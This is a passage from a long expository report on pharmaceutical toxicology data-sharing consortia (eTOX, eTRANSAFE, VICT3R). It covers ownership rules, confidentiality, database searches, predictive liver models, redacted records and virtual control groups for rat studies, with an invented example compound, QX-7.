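The partners packaged the system in virtual machines, which are self-contained software copies of a computer. Because the companies' computer systems differed, they first tried a reduced version to find problems, then wrote standard procedures and installation guides. They were still installing version 2 in 2014, and the final in-house version followed in January 2017, a month after the grant ended.

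Once a company ran the system behind its own firewall, it could search for its most secret compounds without telling anyone and add private data to its own copy. The firewall gave much less protection to the companies that had contributed the data, because their non-confidential studies were now on rivals' computers, where Lhasa was much less able to check how people used them.

### Who owned what

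The basic ownership rules predate eTOX. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI Intellectual Property Policy* (2007) divides a project's knowledge into three categories. Background is what a partner already has and brings to the project, and the partner keeps ownership of it. Foreground is what the project creates, and it belongs to whoever produced it unless the partners agree otherwise. Sideground covers results that fall outside the project's aims, which their owners need not share.

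The report on QX-7 would be background if its owner had listed it. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *Guidance Note for IMI Applicants and Participants* (2010) told companies that nobody gained any right to information that the project agreement did not identify as background. A company could add more later but did not have to, so it could join eTOX without opening the rest of its archive.

The policy also created access rights, which are rights to use what another partner owns, so partners did not have complete control over what they owned. The table shows the terms for foreground and for any background needed to use it.

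| Who wants access | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Project partners | Completing the project | No royalties |
| Partners and companies in the same group | Research, during or after the project | No royalties, or fair and reasonable terms |
| Outsiders | Research, after the project | Fair and reasonable terms |
| Anyone | Selling the project's results as a product | By negotiation, and the owner may refuse |

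"Research" here includes a drug company's use of a project's results to develop and sell its own medicines. If eTOX produced a model that predicts liver damage, a company could use it on its own drug candidates under the research terms, but would have to negotiate before selling the model itself. Fair and reasonable terms can involve money, a time limit or access to something in return.

IPR-Helpdesk's *IP policy in IMI actions* (2008), a guide from an EU-funded advice service, compared these rules with those for ordinary EU research projects. IMI set no deadline for requesting access, and it extended rights to companies' parent firms anywhere in the world. An owner that wanted to deny outsiders access to some of its background had to ask IMI before the project began, and IMI would agree only in exceptional circumstances.

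This is compatible with the eTOX procedure, in which the owner could turn down any outside request, because the policy gave outsiders no rights until the project ended. After that, the consortium planned to license only the non-confidential part of the database.

The partners divided ownership of the project's results according to who had made them. Lhasa owned the eTOX database, and Molecular Networks, a German software firm, owned eTOXsys. Novartis owned the common vocabulary and the software for editing it, and the modellers owned their models. According to the consortium's final report, the companies still owned the data in Lhasa's database.

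Splitting ownership made it possible to sell access after the grant ended while the companies kept their studies. A licence could cover both the data and the database, with royalties divided among the owners. The partners set up a User Board to decide the fees, taking into account each customer's size and number of users, whether it was a business or a university, and whether it brought new data. To attract customers, eight companies donated 96 studies on 58 substances, with identifying details removed, for a sample database.

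IMI's rules had critics from the start. BIO Deutschland's *Position papers 2010* (2010) includes a joint statement that records repeated concerns about the intellectual property policy and the funding model. The League of European Research Universities argued that the rules would discourage academics from taking part, according to Science|Business, a research policy news service. A decade later, Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020) still questioned whether universities and small firms had equal access to data from IMI projects.

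That worry had some basis in eTOX. The companies mostly brought in existing data and could choose what to list. Universities and small firms mostly created new tools, which automatically came under the access rules. These universities and firms also needed the companies' permission to see the confidential structures.

Laverty and Poinot (2014), who were IMI's scientific and legal managers, defended their own organisation's policy in *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) in Collaborative Drug Development in the EU*. Their best argument was that partners had to settle ownership before the work began, which left less to dispute later. The experience of eTOX supports them on ownership, since the published accounts describe no dispute over who owned the data. It supports them less on access, because the partners had not agreed in advance how much data to share openly.

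### What the companies could enforce

Under IMI's policy, the partners made a binding promise not to disclose each other's confidential information or use it for anything outside the project's agreements. The promise covered written information only if the owner had marked it confidential. If somebody revealed a secret in a meeting, the owner had 30 days to confirm in writing that it was confidential. The policy named no penalty for breaking the promise, so a wronged company would have had to rely on its contracts and the courts.

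The companies had more control over publications, because they could act before any harm occurred. A university that wanted to publish eTOX results had to show them to the other partners at least 30 days before submitting the paper. A partner could have its secrets removed or delay the paper by up to three months to apply for a patent.

The separate database protected against rivals better than either rule did, because a member that never received QX-7's structure could not leak it. But this protection depended on Lhasa's honesty and competence, which the companies could check only from outside.

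The promise not to unmask structures was the hardest to enforce. A chemist could try to unmask one on an office computer without anyone finding out. If the chemist's company later produced a similar compound, the structure's owner would struggle to prove where the idea came from, since rivals often work on the same targets and can arrive at similar molecules independently. The promise probably still had some effect, because it made clear to employees that unmasking was forbidden, and a company that wanted to break it would have had to involve staff who might later work for a competitor.

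The members also had to trust each other about what they left out. Each company decided which of its studies to keep private, and nobody else could inspect them. If a company withheld a study because the results were embarrassing, the other members couldn't distinguish that from protecting a legitimate trade secret.

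## eTOX: what the pooled data were used for

### Looking up similar compounds

Pooling the reports let toxicologists count how often drugs caused each kind of damage. Briggs and colleagues found that the most common effect across all species in the April 2014 release was hepatocyte hypertrophy, an enlargement of the liver's main cells.

Toxicologists mostly used the database for read-across, which means predicting a molecule's toxicity from data on similar molecules, according to Sanz and colleagues. This gave them a hypothesis about which organs a molecule from an early-stage project might damage. Briggs reports that one early search led a company to examine particular organs in its first animal studies.

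One search arose from a company's work on a target related to the prostaglandin E receptor, a protein that responds to the body's own hormone-like chemicals. Two of the company's compounds had lowered red cells and haemoglobin in rats' blood and raised immature red cells, platelets and white cells. Both contained a benzoic acid group, and the chemists asked whether removing it would solve the problem.

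The toxicologists first looked up every compound with that group. Only 18% of these compounds had caused blood changes, compared with 26% of all the compounds searched, so the toxicologists concluded that the group was probably not the cause. This evidence was weak because the group occurred in only 1.1% of the compounds, or about 13 at most, so the 18% was about two compounds.

They then searched for the pattern of blood changes itself and found 20 compounds. Two of these blocked a related receptor, and the changes had appeared in dogs as well as rats. Briggs and colleagues took this as a sign of on-target toxicity, in which case removing the acid group would not have helped. But the two compounds also resembled the company's own molecules, so the search could not fully separate the effect of the target from that of the chemistry. Still, the company had a much better lead without dosing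 any more animals.

Searches by target worked only if several companies had pursued the same target. One member found that more than 15% of the compounds in the database addressed a target that other companies had also worked on. The real overlap may have been larger, since the database listed no target for most compounds.

A member could sometimes also compare its own compound with a competitor's, which it would otherwise have had to obtain and test in animals. The comparison was less reliable when the two studies differed, because a two-week study of one compound and a three-month study of another can give different results even if the compounds are equally toxic.

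Companies also used the database to look up impurities that nobody had tested in animals. Researchers used the no-effect doses from the whole pool to check the general safety limit for impurities that do not cause mutations. Their analysis supported the existing view that a patient can take 1 mg a day of such an impurity for life without a safety concern, and suggested that higher limits would be acceptable in short early trials.

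Other analyses examined the animal studies themselves. Briggs and colleagues tested how well blood tests detect liver damage visible under a microscope. The best single marker was alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells. It changed with only 40% of the compounds that damaged the liver, and with 14% of those that did not. Either ALT or a second enzyme changed with 48% of the damaging compounds. Cases and colleagues found that the no-effect dose was typically about half as high in four-week studies as in two-week studies, but they had only 28 studies from one company.

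### Testing a suspicious fragment

Toxicologists could also check whether a chemical fragment tends to occur with a particular kind of damage. If it does, chemists may be able to change the fragment and keep the rest of the molecule. To judge this, toxicologists need a background rate for comparison. Sanz and colleagues report that in four-week rat studies, 965 of 1,854 compounds (about 52%) affected the liver.

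Suppose a fragment occurs in 40 compounds, and 30 of them affect the liver. If the fragment made no difference, we would expect about 20.8 of the 40 to affect the liver. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number would vary by chance, is √(40 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 3.2, so 30 is about 2.9 standard deviations above the expected number. A fragment that made no difference would give a count of 30 or more about once in 400 tries.

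That is a good reason to investigate a fragment that a chemist already suspected. It means much less if the toxicologist found the fragment by searching through 1,000. Even if none of the 1,000 affected the liver, two or three would reach 30 out of 40 by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the toxicologist would have to require 34 out of 40.

Software makes wide searches easy. Pizzo, Lombardo and colleagues (2016), in *A New Structure-Activity Relationship (SAR) Model for Predicting Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, used a program that automatically extracts fragments linked to liver damage. They tested the resulting model on compounds left out of the search, a fifth of their 950 and a separate set of 101. A fragment that stood out by luck is unlikely to do so again in new compounds.

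Sanz and colleagues wrote that a significantly higher rate of damage makes it highly probable that the fragment is the cause. That claim is too strong, even for a single search, because compounds with the same fragment often come from the same project and may also share a target. Forty compounds from three or four projects are much weaker evidence than forty unrelated ones.

The 52% is also uncertain. *Generating Modeling Data From Repeat-Dose Toxicity Reports* (López-Massaguer, Pinto-Gil and colleagues, 2018) used the May 2016 release, in which only 597 of the 1,855 compounds had oral studies of about four weeks in rats or mice. The count of 1,854 therefore probably includes compounds that companies had tested in other ways. If the background rate in comparable studies were 60%, the 30 out of 40 would be only 1.9 standard deviations above expectation.

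### The predictive models

The partners also built nearly 200 predictive models. Sanz and colleagues break most of them down as follows.

| What the models predict | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Safety pharmacology, meaning effects on vital functions such as heartbeat | 97 |
| Organ toxicity in laboratory tests outside the body | 30 |
| How the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug | 29 |
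| How a drug interacts with the proteins that carry chemicals across cell membranes | 26 |
| Organ toxicity in living animals | 12 |

Only 12 of the models predicted organ toxicity in living animals, although that was the main subject of the companies' reports. Modellers could build many of the others from public sources, such as ChEMBL, a database of published results on drug-like molecules. In August 2014, more than four years into the project, the system offered 74 models, none of which used the companies' reports. The number of models is therefore poor evidence that pooling the reports was worthwhile.

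The modellers were slow to use the reports because study findings make poor training labels. To learn to predict liver toxicity, a model needs a list of compounds marked as toxic or harmless to the liver. The reports instead recorded findings such as dead liver cells in some rats on a high dose, or a raised enzyme. The modellers had to decide whether these findings amounted to liver toxicity, given the dose, the number of animals, the controls, and whether the animals were already dying. Some conditions, such as blocked bile flow, also have several possible causes, which a single model cannot easily cover.

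Combining studies was another problem, because each company had designed its studies to assess one compound at a time. The May 2016 release contained 7,156 studies. When López-Massaguer and colleagues searched for studies in which Wistar rats, a common laboratory strain, were dosed by stomach tube for 20 days, they found six, covering four compounds. When they accepted rats and mice of any strain, any oral dosing and a length of about four weeks, they found 883. That was enough to work with, but some apparent differences between compounds would now come from differences in how the studies were done.

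Harmless compounds were especially hard to identify. If a report mentioned no liver damage, the company might have used too low a dose. López-Massaguer and colleagues therefore called a compound harmless only if a company had tested it at 1,000 mg/kg or more and had seen no treatment-related liver damage under the microscope. Very high doses can make animals ill in ways that have little to do with how the drug normally acts, so the modellers relied on the original toxicologists' judgement to filter out such effects.

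Modellers and toxicologists worked on these problems together at four-day meetings the project called hackathons. For the liver, toxicologists sorted the pathologists' terms into broad groups. One group, degenerative damage, included cell death and fatty change. A compound counted as toxic if it had caused any finding in the group.

### How accurate the liver models were

López-Massaguer and colleagues built models for three groups of liver damage, training them on 70% of the compounds and testing them on the rest. *In silico prediction of DILI* (drug-induced liver injury; 2018) reports a later attempt to predict liver necrosis in rats, including a test on confidential compounds from Sanofi. In the table, sensitivity is the share of toxic compounds that the model classified as toxic, and specificity is the share of harmless compounds that it classified as harmless.

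| Damage predicted | Compounds in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative | About 100 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Inflammatory | About 77 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Abnormal cell growth, excluding tumours | About 74 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Necrosis, model using fragments | 66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Necrosis, model using other molecular properties | 66 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1 for random guessing, and to between 1.12 and 1.30 for the first three models. Given 100 toxic and 100 harmless compounds, the model for degenerative damage would catch 67 of the toxic ones and wrongly flag 41 of the harmless ones. López-Massaguer and colleagues meant the models to show that their labels were usable, and doubted that the models were reliable enough for prediction. Their attempts to predict the dose at which damage begins went worse, and the best one was hardly better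 than guessing the average.

The necrosis models did much better, possibly because they predicted a single kind of damage instead of a mixed group. The test was fairly demanding, because the compounds came from a company's confidential files. But these were the best results from several approaches, and picking the best results after a test makes the models look better than they are. The test was also small, with 66 compounds. If half of them were toxic, the sensitivity of 0.81 would have a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The results are promising, but a company would want to see them repeated on its own compounds before using them to drop a drug candidate.

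These models are hard to compare with others in the field because many published models can't be rerun. *Perspective on applicability of data-driven machine learning computational new approach methodologies* reviewed 53 articles on predicting liver toxicity. Only six offered a model that a reader could use directly, and 34 described their models too incompletely to be usable. The eTOX partners documented their models more carefully, following an international standard, and some of the models warned users when a new molecule was too different from the training compounds for a reliable prediction.

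### Whether the pool was representative

Each company chose which studies to contribute, so the pool was not a random sample of the industry's archives. To check whether its compounds were chemically typical, Sanz and colleagues compared more than 100 molecular properties and found that the pool covered much the same range as the companies' internal collections. On average, approved drugs resembled the pool's compounds more closely than they resembled each other.

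These checks are reassuring about the chemistry, but they do not show that the toxicity was typical. A company could have contributed the safer half of a group of similar molecules, and the comparison would have looked the same.

Nearly 20% of the compounds were drugs approved in the United States. That is probably a much larger share than in the companies' archives, since most candidates never reach the market, and it would tilt the pool towards safer compounds. Outsiders could not get the data on abandoned compounds elsewhere, but regulators publish some of the animal data on approved drugs, which made those drugs the least valuable part of the pool. *A new database contains 520 studies investigating the carcinogenicity data* describes a separate collection that includes 2,270 oral repeat-dose studies of pharmaceuticals.

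Fragment searches also missed the quarter of the compounds whose structures were hidden, which can change the result. If companies had hidden structures at random, the 40 compounds in the earlier example would have about 13 hidden counterparts. If only four of those 13 affected the liver, the full result would be 34 out of 53, and the excess would fall from 2.9 to 1.8 standard deviations. But companies probably chose which structures to hide, since they had the strongest reasons to protect compounds close to their current projects. The searchable data were therefore probably thinnest for the newest chemistry, where toxicologists have the least other information.

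The pool also contained little data on slow-developing harm, since only 9% of the studies lasted more than three months. When Briggs and colleagues ranked the organs that drugs damaged most often, the testis was not in the top ten for studies of up to five weeks, but it came third for those lasting more than a year.

Only the companies could measure the selection directly, by comparing a random sample of withheld studies with the contributed ones, because Lhasa never received the withheld studies. The Sanofi test is the closest substitute, and it suggests that what was learned from the pool also applied to at least one member's confidential compounds. But Sanofi had contributed to the pool, so a company outside eTOX might have got worse results.

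### Whether it saved drugs or animals

Nobody seems to have published a measure of how the pool affected drug failures or animal use. The eTOX Consortium's final report describes reducing both as an aim, and lists almost 400 presentations, papers and other publicity activities. Sanz and colleagues say the database helped to reduce animal testing, but do not say how many animals or studies were avoided.

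The evidence of benefit therefore consists of individual cases selected and described by people involved in the project. The cases are believable, and the blood-change search probably saved a company some unnecessary chemistry work. But they do not show how often searches helped, found nothing, or misled someone. Better information also does not always reduce the number of animals used. The company that examined extra organs after a search learned more from its early studies, but it still ran them.

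Measuring the effect on drug failures would have been difficult. A candidate takes years to succeed or fail, companies changed many other things about drug development in those years, and all 13 members had access to the pool, so there was no obvious comparison group. The effect on animal use would have been easier to measure. From the first release onward, companies could have logged each planned study that they cancelled or shortened because of a search of the pool.

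### The database after 2016

After public funding ended, the partners began selling access to eTOXsys in early 2017. According to the Innovative Medicines Initiative, two small firms took charge of maintaining and managing it.

The User Board counted new data as a contribution in kind, so a customer that brought studies could expect to pay less. This was a sensible way to keep the database growing, since the project that had obliged companies to contribute was over. But a discount works only if it is worth more to a company than the trouble of clearing its reports, and clearance had been slow even during the project. The partners do not appear to have published how many customers signed up or how many studies they contributed.

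In January 2025 Lhasa Limited announced that it had bought Molecular Networks, the owner of eTOXsys, so one organisation now held both the database and the software. Lhasa said that existing products and support would continue unchanged, but it did not mention eTOXsys in the announcement and instead highlighted another Molecular Networks product, a safety assessment system popular with cosmetics companies.

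Lhasa's other data pools were still growing at that time. Lhasa Limited's *Data sharing initiative for pharmaceutical excipients expands toxicology database* (2025) is one of a series of news items, dated June 2024 to February 2025, that also announce new data on nitrosamines, aromatic amines, manufacturing intermediates and safe daily limits. None of them reports new eTOX data. It is unclear whether eTOXsys was still on sale in 2025 and 2026, or whether any company was still adding studies to it. By then several of the original partners had moved on to the successor project, eTRANSAFE, and its search platform, ToxHub.

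## eTRANSAFE and VICT3R: sharing single-animal records and control groups

### From group averages to single animals

The eTOX database consisted mostly of group summaries. A summary might list kidney damage in four of ten rats on a high dose, and a high average blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys fail, for the whole group. A user could not tell whether the four rats with kidney damage had the high readings. eTRANSAFE, which followed eTOX and ran from 2017 to 2023, collected a separate record for each animal.

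*eTRANSAFE*, by Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, reports that thirteen drug companies shared almost 10,000 repeat-dose studies that outsiders could not get anywhere else. The earlier eTOX project had gathered 8,196 in seven years. This time the companies exported the records from their laboratory software in SEND, the format the FDA requires, so no contractor had to copy figures from reports. The partners also wrote rules for converting older electronic records into a similar form.

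SEND leaves out the toxicologists' conclusions, so the partners designed an extra table for them and developed software to find them in the text of the study reports. To train the software, 13 toxicologists marked the safety findings in 181 reports, producing more than 3,000 annotated sentences. Pognan and colleagues expected specialists to keep checking what the software extracted.

The project's main aim was to find out how well animal studies predict harm to patients, so it needed human data too. The companies supplied side-effect figures from the periodic safety reports they write for regulators about marketed drugs. They also shared results from laboratory tests of whether their compounds act on unintended targets. A search platform called ToxHub combined these with the animal studies, the old eTOX data and public sources, for a total of 12 databases.

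Searching the animal and human data together was difficult because animal pathologists and doctors use different vocabularies. The partners linked the two vocabularies through a large medical terminology called SNOMED CT. Some animal findings still have few human counterparts, because pathologists examine nearly every organ of a dead rat, while doctors rarely take tissue from people in a trial.

A company could use ToxHub in the cloud or install it on its own computers. By the end of the project, most participating companies had built its tools into their research, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 5*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The summary does not say how often toxicologists used the tools or whether a search changed any decision about a drug.

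### Skin damage in rats, monkeys and patients

To demonstrate ToxHub, Sanz and colleagues examined which animal species best predicts the skin damage that kinase inhibitors, an important class of cancer drugs, can cause in patients. This damage can be severe enough to limit the dose a patient can take.

They found skin data from more than one species for only four drugs: gefitinib, imatinib, nilotinib and vandetanib. They then searched clinical trial records and the FDA's collection of side-effect reports for severe skin reactions to these drugs. Gefitinib, imatinib and vandetanib had various entries, including ulcers and dermatitis. Nilotinib had only a few in the trial records and none in the FDA's collection.

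Rats developed severe skin damage, such as ulcers and thinning, that also occurred in patients taking gefitinib and imatinib. Monkeys were clearly less sensitive, so rats gave the better warning. This is useful to a company choosing its test species, especially since monkeys are more closely related to humans.

But four drugs are too few to establish a rule. The number of side-effect reports also depends on how many people take a drug and how readily doctors report problems, so nilotinib's short list of reports does not prove that it rarely harms the skin. The researchers noted that an earlier analysis of a wider range of drugs had also found rats more informative than monkeys about skin reactions, which is better evidence than their own comparison.

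Even a large pool shrinks quickly when a question needs one class of drug, two animal species and human data. Here it left four drugs, all of them on the market. Abandoned compounds often never reached patients, so they cannot contribute much to this kind of comparison.

### Clearing the studies for release

Halfway through the project, the companies were donating studies much faster than they had in eTOX. Lhasa, again the honest broker, was storing a large archive, but Pognan and colleagues report that the owners had classified 91% of the data as closed to the rest of the consortium.

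The partners surveyed the companies to find out what they needed to hide and how they decided whether to release a study. According to Lhasa Limited, the companies largely agreed on four steps for the decision. They can be applied to QX-7, the invented asthma drug that damaged rats' kidneys:

1. **Are the data already public?** If the company has published the kidney results, it has little left to protect.
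2. **Is the compound still of strategic interest?** The company has abandoned QX-7, but it may be developing a similar molecule.
3. **Is there a patent or legal conflict?** Another firm might own part of QX-7, for example.
4. **Can the classification change later?** The company might open the study once the similar molecule has reached the market or failed.

The guidelines also recommend that each company make these decisions centrally, so that departments do not reach different answers. According to Lhasa, the companies that turned the steps into a standard procedure could respond to requests more effectively. None of the partners' accounts, including Lhasa's, gives a figure for the time this saved.

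In *eTRANSAFE*, a set of recommendations from the project, Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) proposed going further by having senior managers sign one legal agreement based on criteria that all the partners accepted, so that nobody would need approval for each case. They also acknowledged a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by contributing as little as possible. A single agreement would speed up sharing for willing companies, but it wouldn't give reluctant ones a new reason to share.

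The companies expected the security of the shared database to match or exceed that of their own computer systems.

### One record with the names removed

The partners introduced partial sharing for studies that a company would otherwise have kept closed. Other members would see data on the animals and the results, but nothing that identified the compound or its owner. The table shows how the planned redactions would change an invented record of one rat from the QX-7 study.

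| Part of the record | Company's version | Version for other members |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name of the owner | Hidden |
| Study title | Four-week oral study of QX-7 in rats | Hidden |
| Compound | Name, registry number and structure | Hidden |
| Target and mode of action | Blocks a receptor in the airways | Hidden |
| Group label | QX-7, high dose | Hidden |
| Liquid carrying the drug | Water with 0.5% methylcellulose | Hidden |
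| Study director and pathologist | Their names | Hidden |
| Animal | Male Wistar rat, 7 weeks old, 210 g | Visible |
| Dose | 300 mg/kg a day by mouth | Visible |
| Creatinine on day 28 | 95 µmol/L | Visible |
| Kidney under the microscope | Moderate death of tubule cells | Visible |

The partners planned to hide some fields that look harmless. Staff often write the compound's name in the group label, and free-text comments may name a person. European privacy law required the partners to remove staff names.

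A toxicologist at another company could still compare this rat's creatinine with its kidney damage, and doing the same for thousands of rats would show how reliably the blood test detects such damage. The record also helps to show whether rats or dogs are more sensitive to kidney injury. But it is useless for read-across because the compound's structure is hidden.

If the damage is unusual, the toxicologist can ask the owner for more information under a private agreement. The owner can also open the hidden fields later.

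Removing names does not always protect confidential information, however. Pognan and colleagues report that companies sometimes considered the toxic effect itself sensitive, particularly when it was rare or related to how the drug worked. A competitor who recognised the effect might guess the drug's target. Hiding the effect would prevent that, but it would also remove the reason for sharing the study.

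Sanz and colleagues do not say how many of the almost 10,000 studies members could see in full by the end, so it is hard to tell how far partial sharing and the new procedure reduced the 91%.

### Replacing control rats with old records

The companies worried less about sharing the records of control animals, because these animals never receive the drug and their records cannot reveal its effects. The eTRANSAFE partners started collecting these records from four-week rat studies at five companies, aiming to use them in place of live control animals in new studies.

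A typical rat study has one control group and three dose groups, each with ten males and ten females. That makes 80 rats, including 20 controls. In a virtual control group, records of rats from past studies replace some or all of those 20. Replacing all of them would reduce the number of animals by 25%, which is the upper limit the project gave. If a company kept two live controls of each sex, it would use 16 fewer rats, a 20% reduction.

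The past rats have to resemble the new ones. Gurjanov, Kreuchwig and colleagues (2023), in *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups*, list the features to match, drawn from earlier research and regulators' guidelines:

- the rats' sex, strain, age and supplier
- their housing and diet
- how they received the dose, and the liquid that carried it
- how staff collected and processed the tissue

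They also suggest using only studies from the past two to seven years, because laboratory methods change. These criteria remove a lot of data. Gurjanov and colleagues at Bayer began with 114 of the company's rat studies and had 30 left for measuring calcium in male rats.

The researchers then picked rats at random from the remaining records. Using real rats, instead of generating artificial values from the averages, preserves the connections between measurements. For example, a rat with high calcium may also have high phosphate, a pattern that artificial values might lose.

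### How a change of anaesthetic hid a drug's effect

Live controls share the treated rats' room, food and handling. If something unusual happens to all the animals, it affects both groups and largely cancels out when toxicologists compare them. It does not cancel out with past controls:

Apparent effect = true effect + (normal level now − normal level in the past controls)

In a 2018 Bayer study, a drug apparently raised calcium in rats' blood. The average was 2.57 mmol/L in the live controls and 2.69 in the high-dose group. The researchers then put together a pool of controls from past studies, and its average was also about 2.69. Compared with that pool, the high dose seemed to have no effect.

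The cause was the anaesthetic that staff gave the rats before taking blood. Before 2017 Bayer used carbon dioxide, which can raise calcium, and the control rats averaged 2.87. It then switched to isoflurane, which lowers calcium, and the average fell to 2.55. Compared only with the carbon dioxide rats, the drug would have seemed to lower calcium by 0.18. If Bayer had switched the other way, a harmless drug could have seemed to raise calcium by about 0.3.

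SEND files do not record the anaesthetic, so the researchers had to look it up in the study reports. They then drew 500 virtual control groups for each method and tested how often these gave the same statistical result as the original study. The original study found no effect at the low dose and a rise at the other two doses.

| Control group of ten rats | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
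| All virtual, both anaesthetics | 52% | 2% | 5% |
| All virtual, isoflurane only | 74% | 97% | 100% |
| Two live, eight virtual, both anaesthetics | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Two live, eight virtual, isoflurane only | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Five live, five virtual, either pool | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing rats that had been given the right anaesthetic solved most of the problem, but 26% of the virtual groups still produced a false alarm at the low dose. Two live controls helped even when the researchers ignored the anaesthetic, because the researchers excluded past rats whose calcium levels were very different from those of the two live rats.

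Two live rats helped less with phosphate, where the high-dose result matched the original in only 66% of draws. Excluding the rats anaesthetised with carbon dioxide also reduced agreement on body weight at the low dose from 94% to 76%, even though the anaesthetic should not have affected body weight. A filter that improves the results for one measurement can therefore worsen them for another, and a toxicity study has dozens of measurements.

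### Finding drift that nobody wrote down

Many companies use only controls from the past five years. That rule would not have helped Bayer, because the five years before the 2018 study included several in which rats were anesthetized with carbon dioxide. In other cases the rule discards older data that are still good.

Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026), in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*, look for drift in the measurements themselves. Their method divides the history of a measurement, such as calcium, into periods in which the average stays constant. It chooses the division with the lowest total of

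misfit within the periods + β × number of changes

Adding another change never makes the periods fit the data worse, so the method applies a penalty, β, for each one. If β is too low, the method finds too many changes and leaves too few recent rats to use. If β is too high, it misses real changes. The company uses only rats from after the latest change the method finds.

A standard formula sets β at 2 log *n* for *n* measurements. It produced too many changes because it treats every rat as independent, when rats in the same study share a room, a diet and a laboratory. The researchers instead had an expert choose a value that gave biologically plausible periods, so the method still depends on judgement. It can also detect a shift only if the shift is fairly large and enough rats have been measured since, so it would probably not warn a laboratory that changed its rats' food last month.

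Some researchers would rather not use past controls. *GanCtrl* describes an AI model that uses data from a study's treated animals to estimate what 38 blood and urine measurements would have been without the drug. Since these animals come from the new study, drift between years should matter less. But training such a model presumably requires past studies that include treated animals, and companies guard those much more closely than control data.

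### A larger test at Roche

The Bayer study tested virtual controls on a single drug. In *Analysis of rat toxicology studies* (2026), Duchateau-Nguyen, Piraino and colleagues tested them on 40 of Roche's past rat studies, using a database of 16,110 control rats. They looked at three liver enzymes and body weight.

They matched the past rats on strain, sex, starting weight, dosing route and a few other features. They ignored the supplier, the laboratory and the liquid carrying the drug to see whether looser matching would work. For each study, they drew 1,000 virtual groups and kept the 100 whose rats came from the widest mix of past studies, to imitate a pool from several companies.

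The virtual groups fully agreed with the live controls in 46.9% of the comparisons and fully disagreed in 2.6%. In the other 50.5%, most virtual groups agreed with the live controls but some didn't, so the statistical result depended at least partly on which past rats the computer happened to pick. The researchers still thought the study's overall conclusion was unlikely to change. Agreement improved when they kept half of the live controls.

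Many of the disagreements occurred when the live controls had unusually high or low enzyme levels, and the comparison can't show why the levels were unusual. Some may have been unusual by chance, because the groups of live rats were small, and the virtual group may then have been the better guide. In other cases, something in the laboratory may have affected all the animals, including the treated ones, which only live controls could have revealed.

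Each test used a single company's records. Roche's records included studies by outside laboratories, which makes them somewhat more like a shared pool. But neither test shows how well one company's rats can replace another's, which is the main thing to establish about a shared database.

### VICT3R and the regulators

A separate project, VICT3R, took over the work on virtual controls in September 2024. The Innovative Health Initiative, the successor to the partnership that funded eTOX and eTRANSAFE, is supporting it for 42 months. GRIB, a biomedical informatics group in Barcelona, reports in *The IHI VICT3R Consortium Expands with New Partners to Drive Ethical Innovation* that the project has a budget of about €30 million and 37 members, including 23 industry partners, some of which are veterinary and crop science companies. Three contract laboratories, Charles River, Scantox and Labcorp,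 also contribute data.

The honest broker this time is Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and the partners get access under data-sharing agreements. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* says the database held data on more than 100,000 control animals after one year. Dammann and colleagues give the December 2025 total as 101,029 animals from 6,444 studies, about two thirds of them in rats.

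VICT3R first asked regulators to accept virtual controls in dose-range-finding studies. These preliminary studies help a company choose doses for its formal safety study and do not have to follow Good Laboratory Practice. A mistake in a preliminary study matters less because the formal study, with its own live controls, comes afterwards.

In the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Initial Qualification Procedure List of Issues and Replies*, its advisers pointed out that the project's database lacked some measurements EMA recommends for repeat-dose studies. The database had followed international guidelines, which list fewer measurements.

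The agency's response was nevertheless favourable. EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups (VCG)* (2026) was open for public comment from 31 March to 12 May. Its main conclusion, as quoted in a VICT3R presentation, is that virtual controls can replace live ones in dose-range-finding studies in rats if companies follow the project's standard procedure. The Society of Toxicologic Pathology was planning to respond, according to Brewer's *Planned STP Response to EMA Draft Qualification Opinion on VGCs* (2026). It is unclear whether the agency has since adopted a final opinion.

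The draft covers a fairly easy case, since Pognan and colleagues had already written in 2021 that companies could use virtual controls in dose-range-finding studies without formal approval. The agency's support may reassure cautious companies, but most of the potential benefit lies in the formal studies that a regulator examines before a human trial. Pognan and colleagues expected that companies would have to run virtual and live controls side by side for several years before regulators would accept virtual controls in those studies.

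By August 2025 VICT3R was also preparing a submission to the FDA and had begun discussing a guidance document with the OECD, whose test guidelines many laboratories follow.

### Whether control data are easier to share

VICT3R collected data very quickly. By comparison, eTOX had only 15 reports in its database after more than two years, and the eTRANSAFE companies withheld 91% of their early donations from each other. The eTRANSAFE companies agreed that they could share control data without restriction, because nobody could trace a control rat back to a particular drug. That agreement very likely made it easier for VICT3R to collect data.

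VICT3R had other advantages too. By 2024 companies had been producing SEND files for years, and eTRANSAFE had begun assembling control records and working out procedures. It also offered companies a more direct benefit, since using fewer rats saves money on each study. Nobody has compared how long the same company takes to clear control-animal and treated-animal records for sharing, so the effect of secrecy alone is unknown.

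Control records can contain secrets too. Dammann and colleagues called the ten companies in their published analysis Company A to Company J to protect their identities. The liquid that carries the drug is a harder problem, because it may give a competitor hints about the compound's chemistry. eTRANSAFE planned to hide it in partially shared records, but toxicologists often need to know which liquid was used to match past controls with new rats.

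Even when companies disclose the liquid they give control animals, they use so many different ones that few past controls match a new study. Roche's records had 119 descriptions of the liquid in 189 studies. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* names this variety as the main obstacle to building reliable virtual control groups.

The companies also gave up less by sharing control animals because records of untreated animals don't show which molecules cause damage, which was the question eTOX began with. A toxicologist worried about a new molecule's effect on the kidneys can use 100,000 untreated animals to judge what a normal kidney looks like, but still needs records of treated animals to find out which molecules harm it.

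## DataCelerate: a pool run by the companies themselves

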